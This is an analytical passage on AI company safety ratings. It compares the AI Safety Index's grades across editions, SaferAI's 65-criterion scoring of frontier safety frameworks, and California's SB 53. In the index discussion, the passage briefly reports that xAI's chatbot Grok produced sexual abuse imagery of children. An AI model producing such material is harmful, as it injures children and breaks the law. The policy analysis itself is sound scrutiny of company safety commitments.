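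The institute says its grading scales use "absolute performance standards rather than relative rankings". The definitions appear at the end of each domain's evidence sheets. In shortened form, two of them are:

| Grade | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive and clear on risks, thresholds, safeguards and governance | State-of-the-art tests with independent review; no potential for serious harm |
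| B | Robust, with defined thresholds and oversight; minor gaps | Robust tests with limited outside review; serious harms well controlled |
| C | Basic; no clear thresholds or detail on governance | Partial tests with little outside input; serious harms mostly controlled |
| D | Vague on risks and safeguards; unclear accountability | Fragmented tests with no outside review; serious harms poorly controlled |
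| F | No credible framework | No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled |

No definition mentions a competitor, so the scale is absolute in form. But the standard for "state-of-the-art" testing can still change with the industry, because it depends on the best tests anyone has developed.

The definitions for safety frameworks cover how complete and clear a framework is, but they don't set a minimum for what it must require of the company, and none of them mentions pausing. A policy could set out its thresholds and oversight in detail, let the company proceed when safeguards fall short, and still fit the description of a B. The risk assessment scale is stricter in this respect because it also covers whether the company has serious harms under control, which becomes harder as models become more capable.

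### The top three companies in four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first scorecard, *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and followed it with two editions in 2025, *AI Safety Index* (2025) in July and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) in December.

| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6 | 7 | C (2.13) | D+ (1.32) | D+ (1.55) |
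| Summer 2025 | 7 | 6 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | 7 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

All three companies' scores rose sharply between 2024 and the summer of 2025, but the institute also revised its indicators during that time. Most of Anthropic's 0.51-point gain came from the domain now called information sharing, where its grade rose from D+ to A-. That is a rise of 2.4 grade points, which adds 0.4 to an average of six domains. Nobody re-graded the 2024 evidence under the new indicators, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from a change in the company.

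Since then, the overall score has hidden larger movements within the domains:

| Anthropic's grade | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | A- | A- | B+ |

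Anthropic's grade rose every time in only one domain, safety frameworks. Over the same period, the company narrowed its ASL-3 security standard and then replaced its pause commitment with conditions that depend on competitors.

In the summer of 2025, the institute praised Anthropic for not training on user data. That August, Anthropic began training on consumers' conversations unless they opted out. Its grade for current harms fell from B- to C+ in the winter edition, then returned to B- in 2026, even though the policy was still in place. The grades do not show how much the privacy policy affected either grade change, because privacy is only one of nine indicators in this domain and the institute added two others in 2026.

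The average score of the eight companies in both of the last two editions did fall, from 1.56 in the winter of 2025 to 1.39 in the summer of 2026. Nearly all of the loss came from the lower half of the table. xAI fell from 1.17 to 0.65 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost only 0.11 points combined and Meta gained 0.22.

### A higher grade after a retreat

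The winter edition used evidence up to 8 November 2025, and the summer edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy between those dates.

In the 2026 report, the institute writes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta "have weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". It recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. In the conclusion, it says the reviewers found the weakening of these commitments the most troubling development. Yet Anthropic's grade rose from C+ to B- in safety frameworks and from D to D+ in existential safety.

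The institute gave every reviewer all the evidence sheets. The sheet on existential safety states that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause unilaterally, and the sheet on safety frameworks notes that the company's own plans are less ambitious than what it recommends for the industry.

It is less clear how many reviewers objected strongly. In its key findings, the institute reports that "reviewers" said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Its detailed discussion of the domain attributes this judgement to one reviewer, and to Anthropic specifically. If one reviewer gave Anthropic a much lower grade for the retreat and several others gave it higher grades for detail, the average could still rise.

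Not all four retreats happened between the two editions. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, before the 24 June cutoff for evidence in the Summer 2025 edition, so its stable grade in 2026 does not show that reviewers ignored a new retreat. Anthropic's case is a clearer test because its policy changed between one set of grades and the next.

### Which explanations fit the grades

The other companies offer a useful comparison, because some rewrote their frameworks between the two editions and others did not.

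| Company | Framework on the 2026 evidence sheet | New since the winter edition | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 and a compliance framework | Yes | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | No | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Yes | C+ | C |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Yes | D+ | C- |
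| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | No | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | None | | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | None | | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | None | | F | F |

If the reviewers had become more lenient, the companies with unchanged frameworks should have received higher grades, but OpenAI stayed at C+ and xAI fell. A letter grade could hide a small shift, and xAI stopped answering the institute's survey, which may have lowered its grade. Still, the table shows no sign of a large general rise in grades.

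The explanation that best fits the reviewers' comments is that Anthropic gave them more to read. They judged its framework the most detailed and credited its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and threat modelling. They also mentioned the officer responsible for the policy, the external reviews of Risk Reports, and a roughly annual outside check on whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. These features fit the definition of a B, which includes defined thresholds and oversight, much better than that of a C.

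Part of this material comes from a second document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, last updated in March 2026. It covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, for which the Responsible Scaling Policy has no thresholds. It also defines large-scale harm in numbers, for instance as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. The institute links the companies' fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union.

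In 2026 the institute also added provisions of three US state laws to the evidence sheets, which already showed the EU's code of practice next to the company documents. It told reviewers to treat the provisions as context, not as a grading rubric, but a document written to satisfy them is still likely to look complete beside them. The frameworks sheet does not list OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published only in May 2026. Anthropic may therefore have received credit for a kind of document that OpenAI also had.

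More documentation did not guarantee a better grade. Google DeepMind updated its framework but dropped from C+ to C, and reviewers criticised its unclear decision-making authority and lack of an audit. Meta earned a higher grade for its new framework, although the institute counts Meta among the companies that retreated. This suggests that reviewers responded to the content of the frameworks, particularly governance, but did not let a weaker pause commitment outweigh improvements elsewhere.

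The reviewers considered the compliance framework, the Risk Reports and the outside checks together and gave a single grade, so the evidence does not show how much each contributed to Anthropic's rise.

A change in the panel could also have produced the rise. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left after the winter edition and Robert Trager joined, while six reviewers stayed. The institute describes the panel as largely unchanged. Suppose, though, that all of them graded safety frameworks, that the six who stayed gave Anthropic an average of 2.7 both times, and that the two who left had given it 1.7. The winter average would have been

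(6 × 2.7 + 2 × 1.7) / 8 = 2.45,

which is a C+. If the new reviewer also gave 2.7, the summer average would be 2.7, a B-, although nobody had changed their mind. These grades are invented, but the published letters do not rule them out. The effect of one person could be even larger, since not everyone grades every domain.

The size of the rise is uncertain too. If the institute converts domain scores to letters the same way as overall scores, a C+ covers 2.3 to just under 2.7, and a B- covers 2.7 to just under 3.0. Anthropic could therefore have gained anywhere from 0.01 to almost 0.7 points. The institute could answer most of these questions by publishing the numerical scores for each domain and the grades given by the six reviewers who served both times, without naming any of them.

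### How averaging and discretion affect the score

Averaging explains why the loss of the pause commitment could hardly have changed the overall score, though not why the safety frameworks grade rose. The evidence on that commitment appears most directly under existential safety strategy, one of four indicators in its domain. Suppose every reviewer weighted the four equally and lowered Anthropic's grade for strategy by a full letter. The domain score would fall by 1/4 = 0.25, and the overall score by 0.25/6, or about 0.04. If the reviewers also took a full letter off one of the four safety frameworks indicators, the overall score would fall by about 0.08 in total.

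Improvements elsewhere can easily cancel a loss of that size. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's grades fell in two domains and rose in four, and its overall score changed by 0.01. A company could deliberately drop a promise that is hard to keep and preserve its score by publishing several documents that take less effort.

Because reviewers choose how to weight the evidence, the index is more sensitive to things that a formula would miss. Google DeepMind and xAI had the same average scores on three safety benchmarks in the current harms domain: 0.87 on HELM Safety, 0.77 on AIR-Bench and 0.57 on TrustLLM. But Google DeepMind received a C and xAI an F. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its chatbot Grok had produced sexual abuse imagery of children, which the benchmark averages did not capture.

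Reviewers' discretion also means that the fixed definitions do not fully determine the grades. An F is defined as having no credible safety framework, yet Alibaba Cloud, which has published no framework, rose from F to D-. The institute explains that reviewers gave Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai some credit for having dedicated safety teams, and that companies without a framework could gain a little for signing shared commitments. Giving this credit may be fair to the companies.

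So two reviewers could read the same sheet, follow the same instructions and give Anthropic quite different grades if one cares most about detail and the other about the pause commitment. The institute acknowledges that letting experts weight the indicators can conflict with keeping the grading consistent.

### Did the reviewers grade against the peer group?

The sheets put the companies side by side, which makes comparison easy, and much of the praise is also comparative. Anthropic's framework, for example, is "comparatively detailed" and its transparency "industry-leading". In existential safety, reviewers found no explicit safety strategy at any of the top three companies. The institute explains that these companies outscored the others only because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

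In the winter edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for their frameworks. In the summer edition, they got a B-, C+ and C respectively. One would expect these summer grades if reviewers first ranked the frameworks and then chose letters to match, but also if they read each framework separately and found real differences.

The highest grade for existential safety was D+, and the average of the eight returning companies fell, so the reviewers clearly did not grade on a curve that automatically gives the best company an A. But comparison could still have affected the gaps between companies' grades or tipped a borderline grade. A direct test would be to have reviewers grade Anthropic's policy from before February 2026 and its replacement, with company names removed and no other company's policy shown. If they preferred the new policy, the rise would reflect their view of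 its content. If they preferred the old one, comparison with peers or a change in the panel would become more likely explanations.

### Taking the lead with a lower grade

In risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+, while Google DeepMind stayed at C+. The institute reports in its first key finding that "OpenAI now leads in Risk Assessment", although OpenAI's grade fell by two steps in the same edition.

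The reviewers identified several gaps in this domain, including the absence of human uplift trials, which compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without an AI model. In the summer of 2025, the institute praised Anthropic as the only company to run such trials for biological risks. By 2026, no company had run one for its flagship model under review. Anthropic had run one for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Claude Opus 4.7, the model on the evidence sheet. The institute found no mention of a randomised trial by OpenAI since GPT-5's system card.

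Almost no company had independent experts check its safety evaluations, and companies rarely examined the risks of using new models internally. OpenAI was the only company to explain how its external tests related to internal use. This made it more transparent than its competitors, but the explanation also revealed a weakness, because the tests finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

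These gaps are consistent with the lower grades, although the institute does not say which ones reviewers weighted most. Independent checks were lacking across the industry, so a ranking could not show that gap. But the fall in grades shows that the index can register a decline by the leading company.

Other grades fell as well. Anthropic went from A- to B+ in information sharing, and OpenAI went from B to B-. OpenAI also dropped from C+ to C in governance. Google DeepMind improved from C to B- in information sharing, but its overall score fell slightly.

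### What the institute and the press put first

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives its ranking of companies more prominence than an absolute finding, the retreat from pause commitments. The institute's list of key findings begins with the three companies that "stay on top", followed by Meta's rise and xAI's fall in the ranking. The retreat comes sixth of nine. In the two-page summary, the scorecard and the ranking are on the first page and the retreat is on the second. Axios, by contrast, put the retreat in its headline.

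Coverage of earlier editions also noted how low the grades were. Time reported in 2024 that even Anthropic, which ranked highest, had received only a C. Fortune (2025) called the Ds and Fs for existential safety perhaps the most glaring result of the winter edition. *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025), published by Euronews, reported that none of the eight companies had a credible plan to prevent catastrophic risks.

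The Future of Life Institute's publicity compared companies both with a standard and with each other. The headline of its winter press release, Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, also said that the top performers had widened the gap. A gap can widen because the leaders improve or because the others get worse. In 2026 a headline on the institute's website announced the new rankings and added that "Nobody Gets an A".

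These few articles don't represent press coverage in general, but they show that a ranking need not hide a low standard, as long as the publisher also explains what the grades mean. Readers can't tell from the ranking or the low grades that Anthropic's framework grade had risen after the change that the same report criticised. To notice that, they have to compare the domain grades in two editions and know how the policy changed in between.

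### Objections to the index

Several reviewers hold strong public views about the dangers of advanced AI. When the Summer 2025 edition came out, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said companies were building systems "over which we will inevitably lose control". In 2026 David Krueger of the University of Montreal called the lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the index. A less worried panel might have given higher grades throughout, especially for existential safety.

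Such views could affect how high the grades are more than whether they rise or fall. Russell and Krueger served on all four panels, so their general pessimism cannot easily explain why Anthropic's framework grade kept rising. Russell also complained in 2026 that companies had backed away from promises to release systems only with adequate safeguards, which makes the higher grade from a panel that included him more surprising.

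Some indicators reflect the institute's own outlook. Companies can earn credit when their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, when they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence development until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and when they answer the institute's survey. A company that sincerely believes these risks are exaggerated is at a disadvantage, even if its products cause little harm. The institute could reply that companies building very powerful systems should take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, and that it publishes the evidence so readers can apply their own weights.

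Companies that publish the weights of their frontier models, such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, have another ground for complaint. One indicator assesses whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which is hardly possible once anyone can download it. Publishing weights also has benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model on its own computers without sending data to the developer. The index recognises this benefit in its privacy indicator, but each reviewer decides how to weigh it against the weaker safeguards.

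But openness alone does not explain Mistral's last place. The company had published no safety framework of its own, did not answer the survey, and had the worst average on each of the four benchmark collections among the companies with results.

In the summer of 2025, the institute acknowledged that it was scoring Chinese companies on norms of self-governance and disclosure that are less common in China, where binding rules already existed. Later editions include summaries of Chinese regulation to help reviewers interpret the evidence. These summaries may reduce the bias, but they also give reviewers another reason to depart from the written definitions, as the grades for companies without frameworks suggest.

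The index's most serious limitation is that it relies on what companies choose to publish. The institute says it cannot always tell whether a company is doing little about safety or just disclosing little. It also has to assume that official reports are true. A company can therefore raise its grades by documenting its existing practices better, and a company that quietly weakens a safeguard may keep its grade.

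For example, the institute says it cannot assess what companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Protection against theft by states is among the commitments that Anthropic turned into a recommendation for the industry in February 2026. Anthropic's grade would probably have been the same whether its actual security improved or worsened after that.

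## SaferAI's scoring against 65 fixed criteria

The AI Safety Index takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, but its own reviewers do the grading. SaferAI also scores the frameworks itself, using a method that leaves less to the individual grader. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and later revised, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and gave a reason for each of the 780 judgements.

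The criteria come from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They form four parts of equal weight:

- Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and how it traces the path from a model to a harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and later monitoring.
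- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, who audits, and what outsiders learn.

Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, not system cards or research papers, because a framework is an ongoing commitment, while a paper may describe something a company did once. For Anthropic, they scored version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left out the separate compliance framework, which the AI Safety Index later included.

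### From a sentence to a score

Each criterion has a checklist, and a framework can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework never mentions the subject, 50 means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 means it could hardly do better. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may".

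One criterion measures how well a framework covers the risks that researchers have already described. Stelling and colleagues look for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and only version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework included all four. A second criterion covers whether the company justifies leaving out other risks, which most companies do not. The study reports 43 percent for Google DeepMind on the two criteria combined. This is the rounded average of 75 percent for coverage and 10 percent for justification, the only two grades on the scale that produce it.

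The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025) reproduces the weights SaferAI used in mid-2025. Coverage counts for half of the score on known risks, which counts for 40 percent of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total. Google DeepMind's grade for coverage therefore contributes

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.0375,

or 3.75 of the 20 percentage points it scored overall. Moving from 50 to 75 percent on this one criterion is worth 1.25 points.

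### Three readings of the same table

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
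| Median of all twelve | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

SaferAI ranks Anthropic first and Cohere last. But Anthropic leads OpenAI by a single point, so a slightly different grade on one heavily weighted criterion could reverse their order. The middle of the ranking also depends on what a grader counts. Meta finishes just above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking because it commits more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman that also considers safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

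The peer ceiling is the score a developer would get by adopting, on every criterion, the best practice that any peer has already put in writing. Stelling and colleagues calculated it by taking the highest score on each of the 65 criteria and applying the usual weights. The result is 54 percent, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying existing text. In governance, for example, a company could combine the risk committee of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, with OpenAI's safety advisory group and Anthropic's officer responsible for the policy.

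It is less certain whether frontier developers could keep all these promises. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI scored highest. Such companies may have better ideas, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

No company reaches 50 percent in any of the four parts. Even combining the best of the existing texts would earn only 54 percent, the peer ceiling. The study suggests different reasons for the low scores in governance and risk analysis. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk officers and audits, so the low governance scores look like a failure to adopt known practices. In risk analysis, even the peer ceiling is low, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to set good numerical thresholds for AI.

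The study's discussion gives the overall ceiling as 51 percent instead of 54. The difference comes from risk analysis, where the ceiling is 39 percent in the results and 28 in the discussion:

(47 + 39 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 53.75, but (47 + 28 + 54 + 75) / 4 = 51.

The higher figure is more plausible. OpenAI alone scored 28 percent in that part, and other companies beat it on several of the criteria.

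### The ceiling can fall too

The 65 criteria are an absolute standard, but the peer ceiling depends on what companies currently promise. G42 scored 90 percent for its management risk committee, and the next best company, Meta, scored 25 percent. If G42 dropped the committee from its framework, the ceiling on that criterion would fall to 25 percent, and every other company would be closer to it without changing anything.

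The scores for pausing show a different weakness in using the ceiling as a target. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50 percent for their policies on halting development when safeguards fall short. The other eight companies scored 25 percent or less. The ceiling would stay at 50 percent if one of the four abandoned its policy, so it can miss a retreat by a single company. It would drop only if all four abandoned theirs, and that would lower the target.

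Suppose the overall ceiling fell from 54 to 45 percent while Anthropic's framework stayed the same. Anthropic would rise from 63 to 76 percent of the ceiling, but its score against the criteria would still be 34 percent. A reader with both figures could tell that its peers had gotten worse.

### What weakened between versions

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the researchers could score both versions against the same criteria. The table shows the changes they list as weaker.

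| Company | Earlier text | Later text | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside attackers will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications | Outside verification, outside replication of tests, external audit |
| xAI | "Would" in its commitments; immediate notice to law enforcement | "May" throughout | Outside verification, audit, escalation, information sharing |
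| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Monitoring draws on misuse incidents, further tests, statistics and new threat models | "Post-market monitoring" | Checks that safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Checks that safeguards still work |
| Google DeepMind | Specific weapons abilities; two cyber thresholds with numbers; twofold research acceleration | "Uplift in reference scenarios"; one cyber definition; no factor of two | Definition of thresholds, risk tolerance |
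| Google DeepMind | No rule on added risk relative to competitors | Such comparisons can help justify deployment | Risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind | Three named councils review decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does | Advice and challenge |

A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Promising to update one gives a company less discretion than promising to consider an update, even if the company does the same work either way.

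xAI also dropped specific capability thresholds that had appeared in its February draft. By the time it published the final text in August, it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. Under the draft, readers could have asked what followed from that result. The Future of Life Institute notes that the final version does set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for loss of control, but it applies them to the risk left after safeguards.

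The row on competitors is incomplete. Stelling and colleagues are right that the comparison of added risk was new, but they do not mention that the same revision removed version 2.0's broader competitor clause.

They also list only losses, though both companies gained elsewhere. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it covers. xAI identified five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should withhold help, an approach the study calls the leading practice in the industry. Two revisions are too few to show how companies usually change their frameworks, but they show that changing "will" to "may" can lower a company's score against fixed criteria.

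### Stated tolerances and change logs

A risk tolerance is the largest risk a company is willing to accept. It is most useful when it combines a probability, a severity and a period, as in SaferAI's example of a less than 1 percent chance of more than $500 million in damage per year. None of the twelve frameworks has a tolerance of this kind. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not give the probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either term, and scored 10 percent on describing its tolerance. Meta scored 75 percent because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area.

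If a company writes that it accepts a 1 percent risk and later changes the figure to 3 percent, anyone can see the difference. A company that only calls its risk "acceptable" could triple the risk it accepts without changing its wording. Stating a number also limits what a company can justify by pointing to its rivals. Suppose a company tolerates a 1 percent yearly risk of some catastrophe, all existing models together already pose a 3 percent risk, and its new model would add 0.1 percentage points. Even though its own addition is small, the company would have to explain why it is going ahead when the total is about three times its tolerance.

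A tolerance is only as useful as the estimate a developer compares with it, and a developer that wants to release a model could choose assumptions that keep the estimate below the tolerance. Even so, a published tolerance would give critics a specific calculation to dispute.

A change log that gives the old wording, the new wording and the reason lets readers find a weakened promise without having saved the previous version. Critics can also check whether the stated reason fits the change, which helps them tell a correction from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues contrast the revisions by xAI and Google DeepMind with Anthropic's version 3.0, which has a changelog going back to September 2023 and was published with extensive reasoning. Karnofsky began *responsible scaling policy v3* by predicting that some readers would be upset about the move away from hard commitments.

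Google DeepMind's announcement of version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, by Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), called it "our most comprehensive approach yet" and emphasised the wider range of risks. A framework can cover more risks while several older promises become vaguer, and a line-by-line log of the changes would have shown both. But a log doesn't prevent a company from dropping a commitment, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause commitment and explained at length why.

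### How much discretion a framework should leave

Most frameworks leave the most important decisions open. Companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate". OpenAI makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. At Anthropic, under version 2.2, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the final decision. Several companies also promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance.

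Competitor clauses add another kind of discretion. Stelling and colleagues share the worry that these clauses let companies' standards fall together, but they also report the Frontier Model Forum's view that a fixed threshold could disadvantage a careful company when its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Both concerns can be right, and if they are, the companies would need some way to coordinate.

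Discretion in a framework is worse for some purposes than for others. A company still learning to manage an unfamiliar risk has good reason to keep its plans flexible, but regulators, investors and the public need to predict what a company will do and to check afterwards whether it did. According to the study, current frameworks are better suited to learning, and outside audits can partly replace firm wording. The scoring gives credit for such audits on some criteria.

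The gap varies by area. Companies describe how they protect model weights more precisely than how they prevent misuse, with peer ceilings of 74 and 40 percent respectively. Information security is an old field with established protocols, and no comparable protocols exist for preventing misuse of AI models. Measures against loss of control are the weakest, with a median of 6 percent.

### How the scores moved

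SaferAI first published ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 to 5. According to Time's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI zero. SaferAI then switched to percentages and began counting only the frameworks. By mid-2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had lower scores than in 2024, and OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind, but these changes may be partly due to the narrower evidence. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

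| Company | Mid-2025 | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 18% | 16% |

Google DeepMind's total was the same before and after its September 2025 revision. Its score for known risks rose from 18 to 43 percent, which adds 2.5 points to the total under the mid-2025 weights, so it must have lost about as many points elsewhere.

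Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that scores are comparable over time, but their reading of a text can still change. OpenAI's score for known risks rose from 30 to 63 percent over the same months, although OpenAI had issued no new framework since April 2025. The graders checked scores for consistency between companies whenever a framework changed, so the most likely explanation is that they reassessed the same text. Under the same weights, the increase adds 3.3 points to OpenAI's total, which is more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. Small changes in the totals are therefore poor evidence that a company has changed its promises.

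All these figures predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework. The Future of Life Institute reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B- that month, but that grade cannot substitute for a SaferAI score.

Under the study's criteria, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy should lose points in at least three places. Anthropic scored 50 percent for halting development because of a promise that the new version removed. It also scored 50 percent for the tone its leadership sets, and the evidence the study quoted for that score included a pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The new version removed that pledge too. Finally, the study credited Anthropic with planning an "affirmative case" for its most autonomous models, but the new version turned that plan into a recommendation for the industry.

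Another change should help Anthropic's score for external review, which was 75 percent under version 2.2. Anthropic lost marks because the reviewers checked only whether it had followed its procedures, and version 3.0 adds outside review of the substance of some Risk Reports. Version 3.0 also keeps an officer responsible for the policy, a criterion on which Anthropic scored 75 percent.

The loss of the pause commitment might barely change Anthropic's total score. An average criterion carries 1/65 of the weight, about 1.5 percent. If the criterion on halting development had that weight, a fall from 50 percent to zero would lower the total by about 0.8 percentage points. Averaging causes the same problem in the AI Safety Index, but a reader of SaferAI's scores can look up the single criterion.

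### What a score for a document leaves out

A framework can promise more than a company does. xAI scored 75 percent for committing to tell the public about its risks, yet it launched Grok 4 without a system card. A company can also have careful internal procedures but describe them in only two sentences. Stelling and colleagues respond that the criteria cover what a company ought to document publicly, so a low score at least means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. Public scoring could also encourage companies to add promises mainly for their reputation.

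The criteria mostly reward having a rule, regardless of how strict it is. Anthropic scored 100 percent for the frequency of its tests because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power, even though it had doubled the interval from three months to six in October 2024. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 percent with a three-month interval. A company can loosen a requirement and keep full marks as long as it still states one. The scoring of thresholds has the same weakness, since a company can define them clearly but set them too high.

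Graders must use judgement at every step, despite the checklists. One researcher first scored three of the four parts, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Reasonable graders could still disagree about whether a passage is "partially" or "moderately" adequate, which changes the score on that criterion by 25 percentage points. The study publishes the quotations behind each score, so a critic can challenge a particular grade instead of the whole ranking.

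The choice of criteria is also open to challenge. Aviation and nuclear power developed their methods over decades, using accident records that AI developers don't have, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A low score may be natural for a young field. Some borrowed practices may not work for AI, and some necessary ones may not exist yet, so a framework that scored 100 percent could still leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The case for borrowing is strongest in governance, because developers can arrange an independent audit or give a risk officer real authority without solving any open problem in AI research.

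## What the laws compare a developer with

SaferAI can score a framework against fixed criteria, but it cannot make a company meet them. Governments can, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with penalties for frontier developers. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. All of these set fixed duties to publish and report, but they largely let each company decide in its own framework how safe a model has to be.

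### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

Under SB 53, a covered company must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest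 company covered.

Two companies can therefore act the same way while only one breaks the law. If one promises outside tests before every release, the other promises to consider them, and both release a model without any, only the first has violated its framework. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", the same change that lowered xAI's score with SaferAI.

Other parts of SB 53 use other comparisons:

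| Provision | What it compares a developer or model with |
|---|---|
| Comply with the published framework | The developer's own promise |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | A fixed deadline |
| Treat a risk as catastrophic above 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | A fixed amount of harm |
| Leave out risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere | Sources other than AI models of this kind |
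| Match or exceed the industry's best practice in disclosure | Peers, but only as encouragement |

The voluntary promises to publish safety reports lacked a fixed deadline, but the law now requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk before or when it deploys a new frontier model. It can do so in a system card or another document, so a launch without a card, like that of Grok 4.5, does not by itself prove a violation.

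SB 53's rule on publicly available information keeps competitors' models out of the baseline. If a model gives out dangerous information, its developer can defend it by showing that a textbook contains much the same information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it out. So a rival's careless release does not reduce the risk that counts under the law. But the rule only defines catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not forbid a company from putting a competitor clause in its framework.

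The law's scope could become relative over time. Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that they still describe models and developers at the frontier. If the legislature raised the computing threshold to keep pace, an older model could fall outside the law without becoming safer. The legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

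### Lowering a promise lawfully

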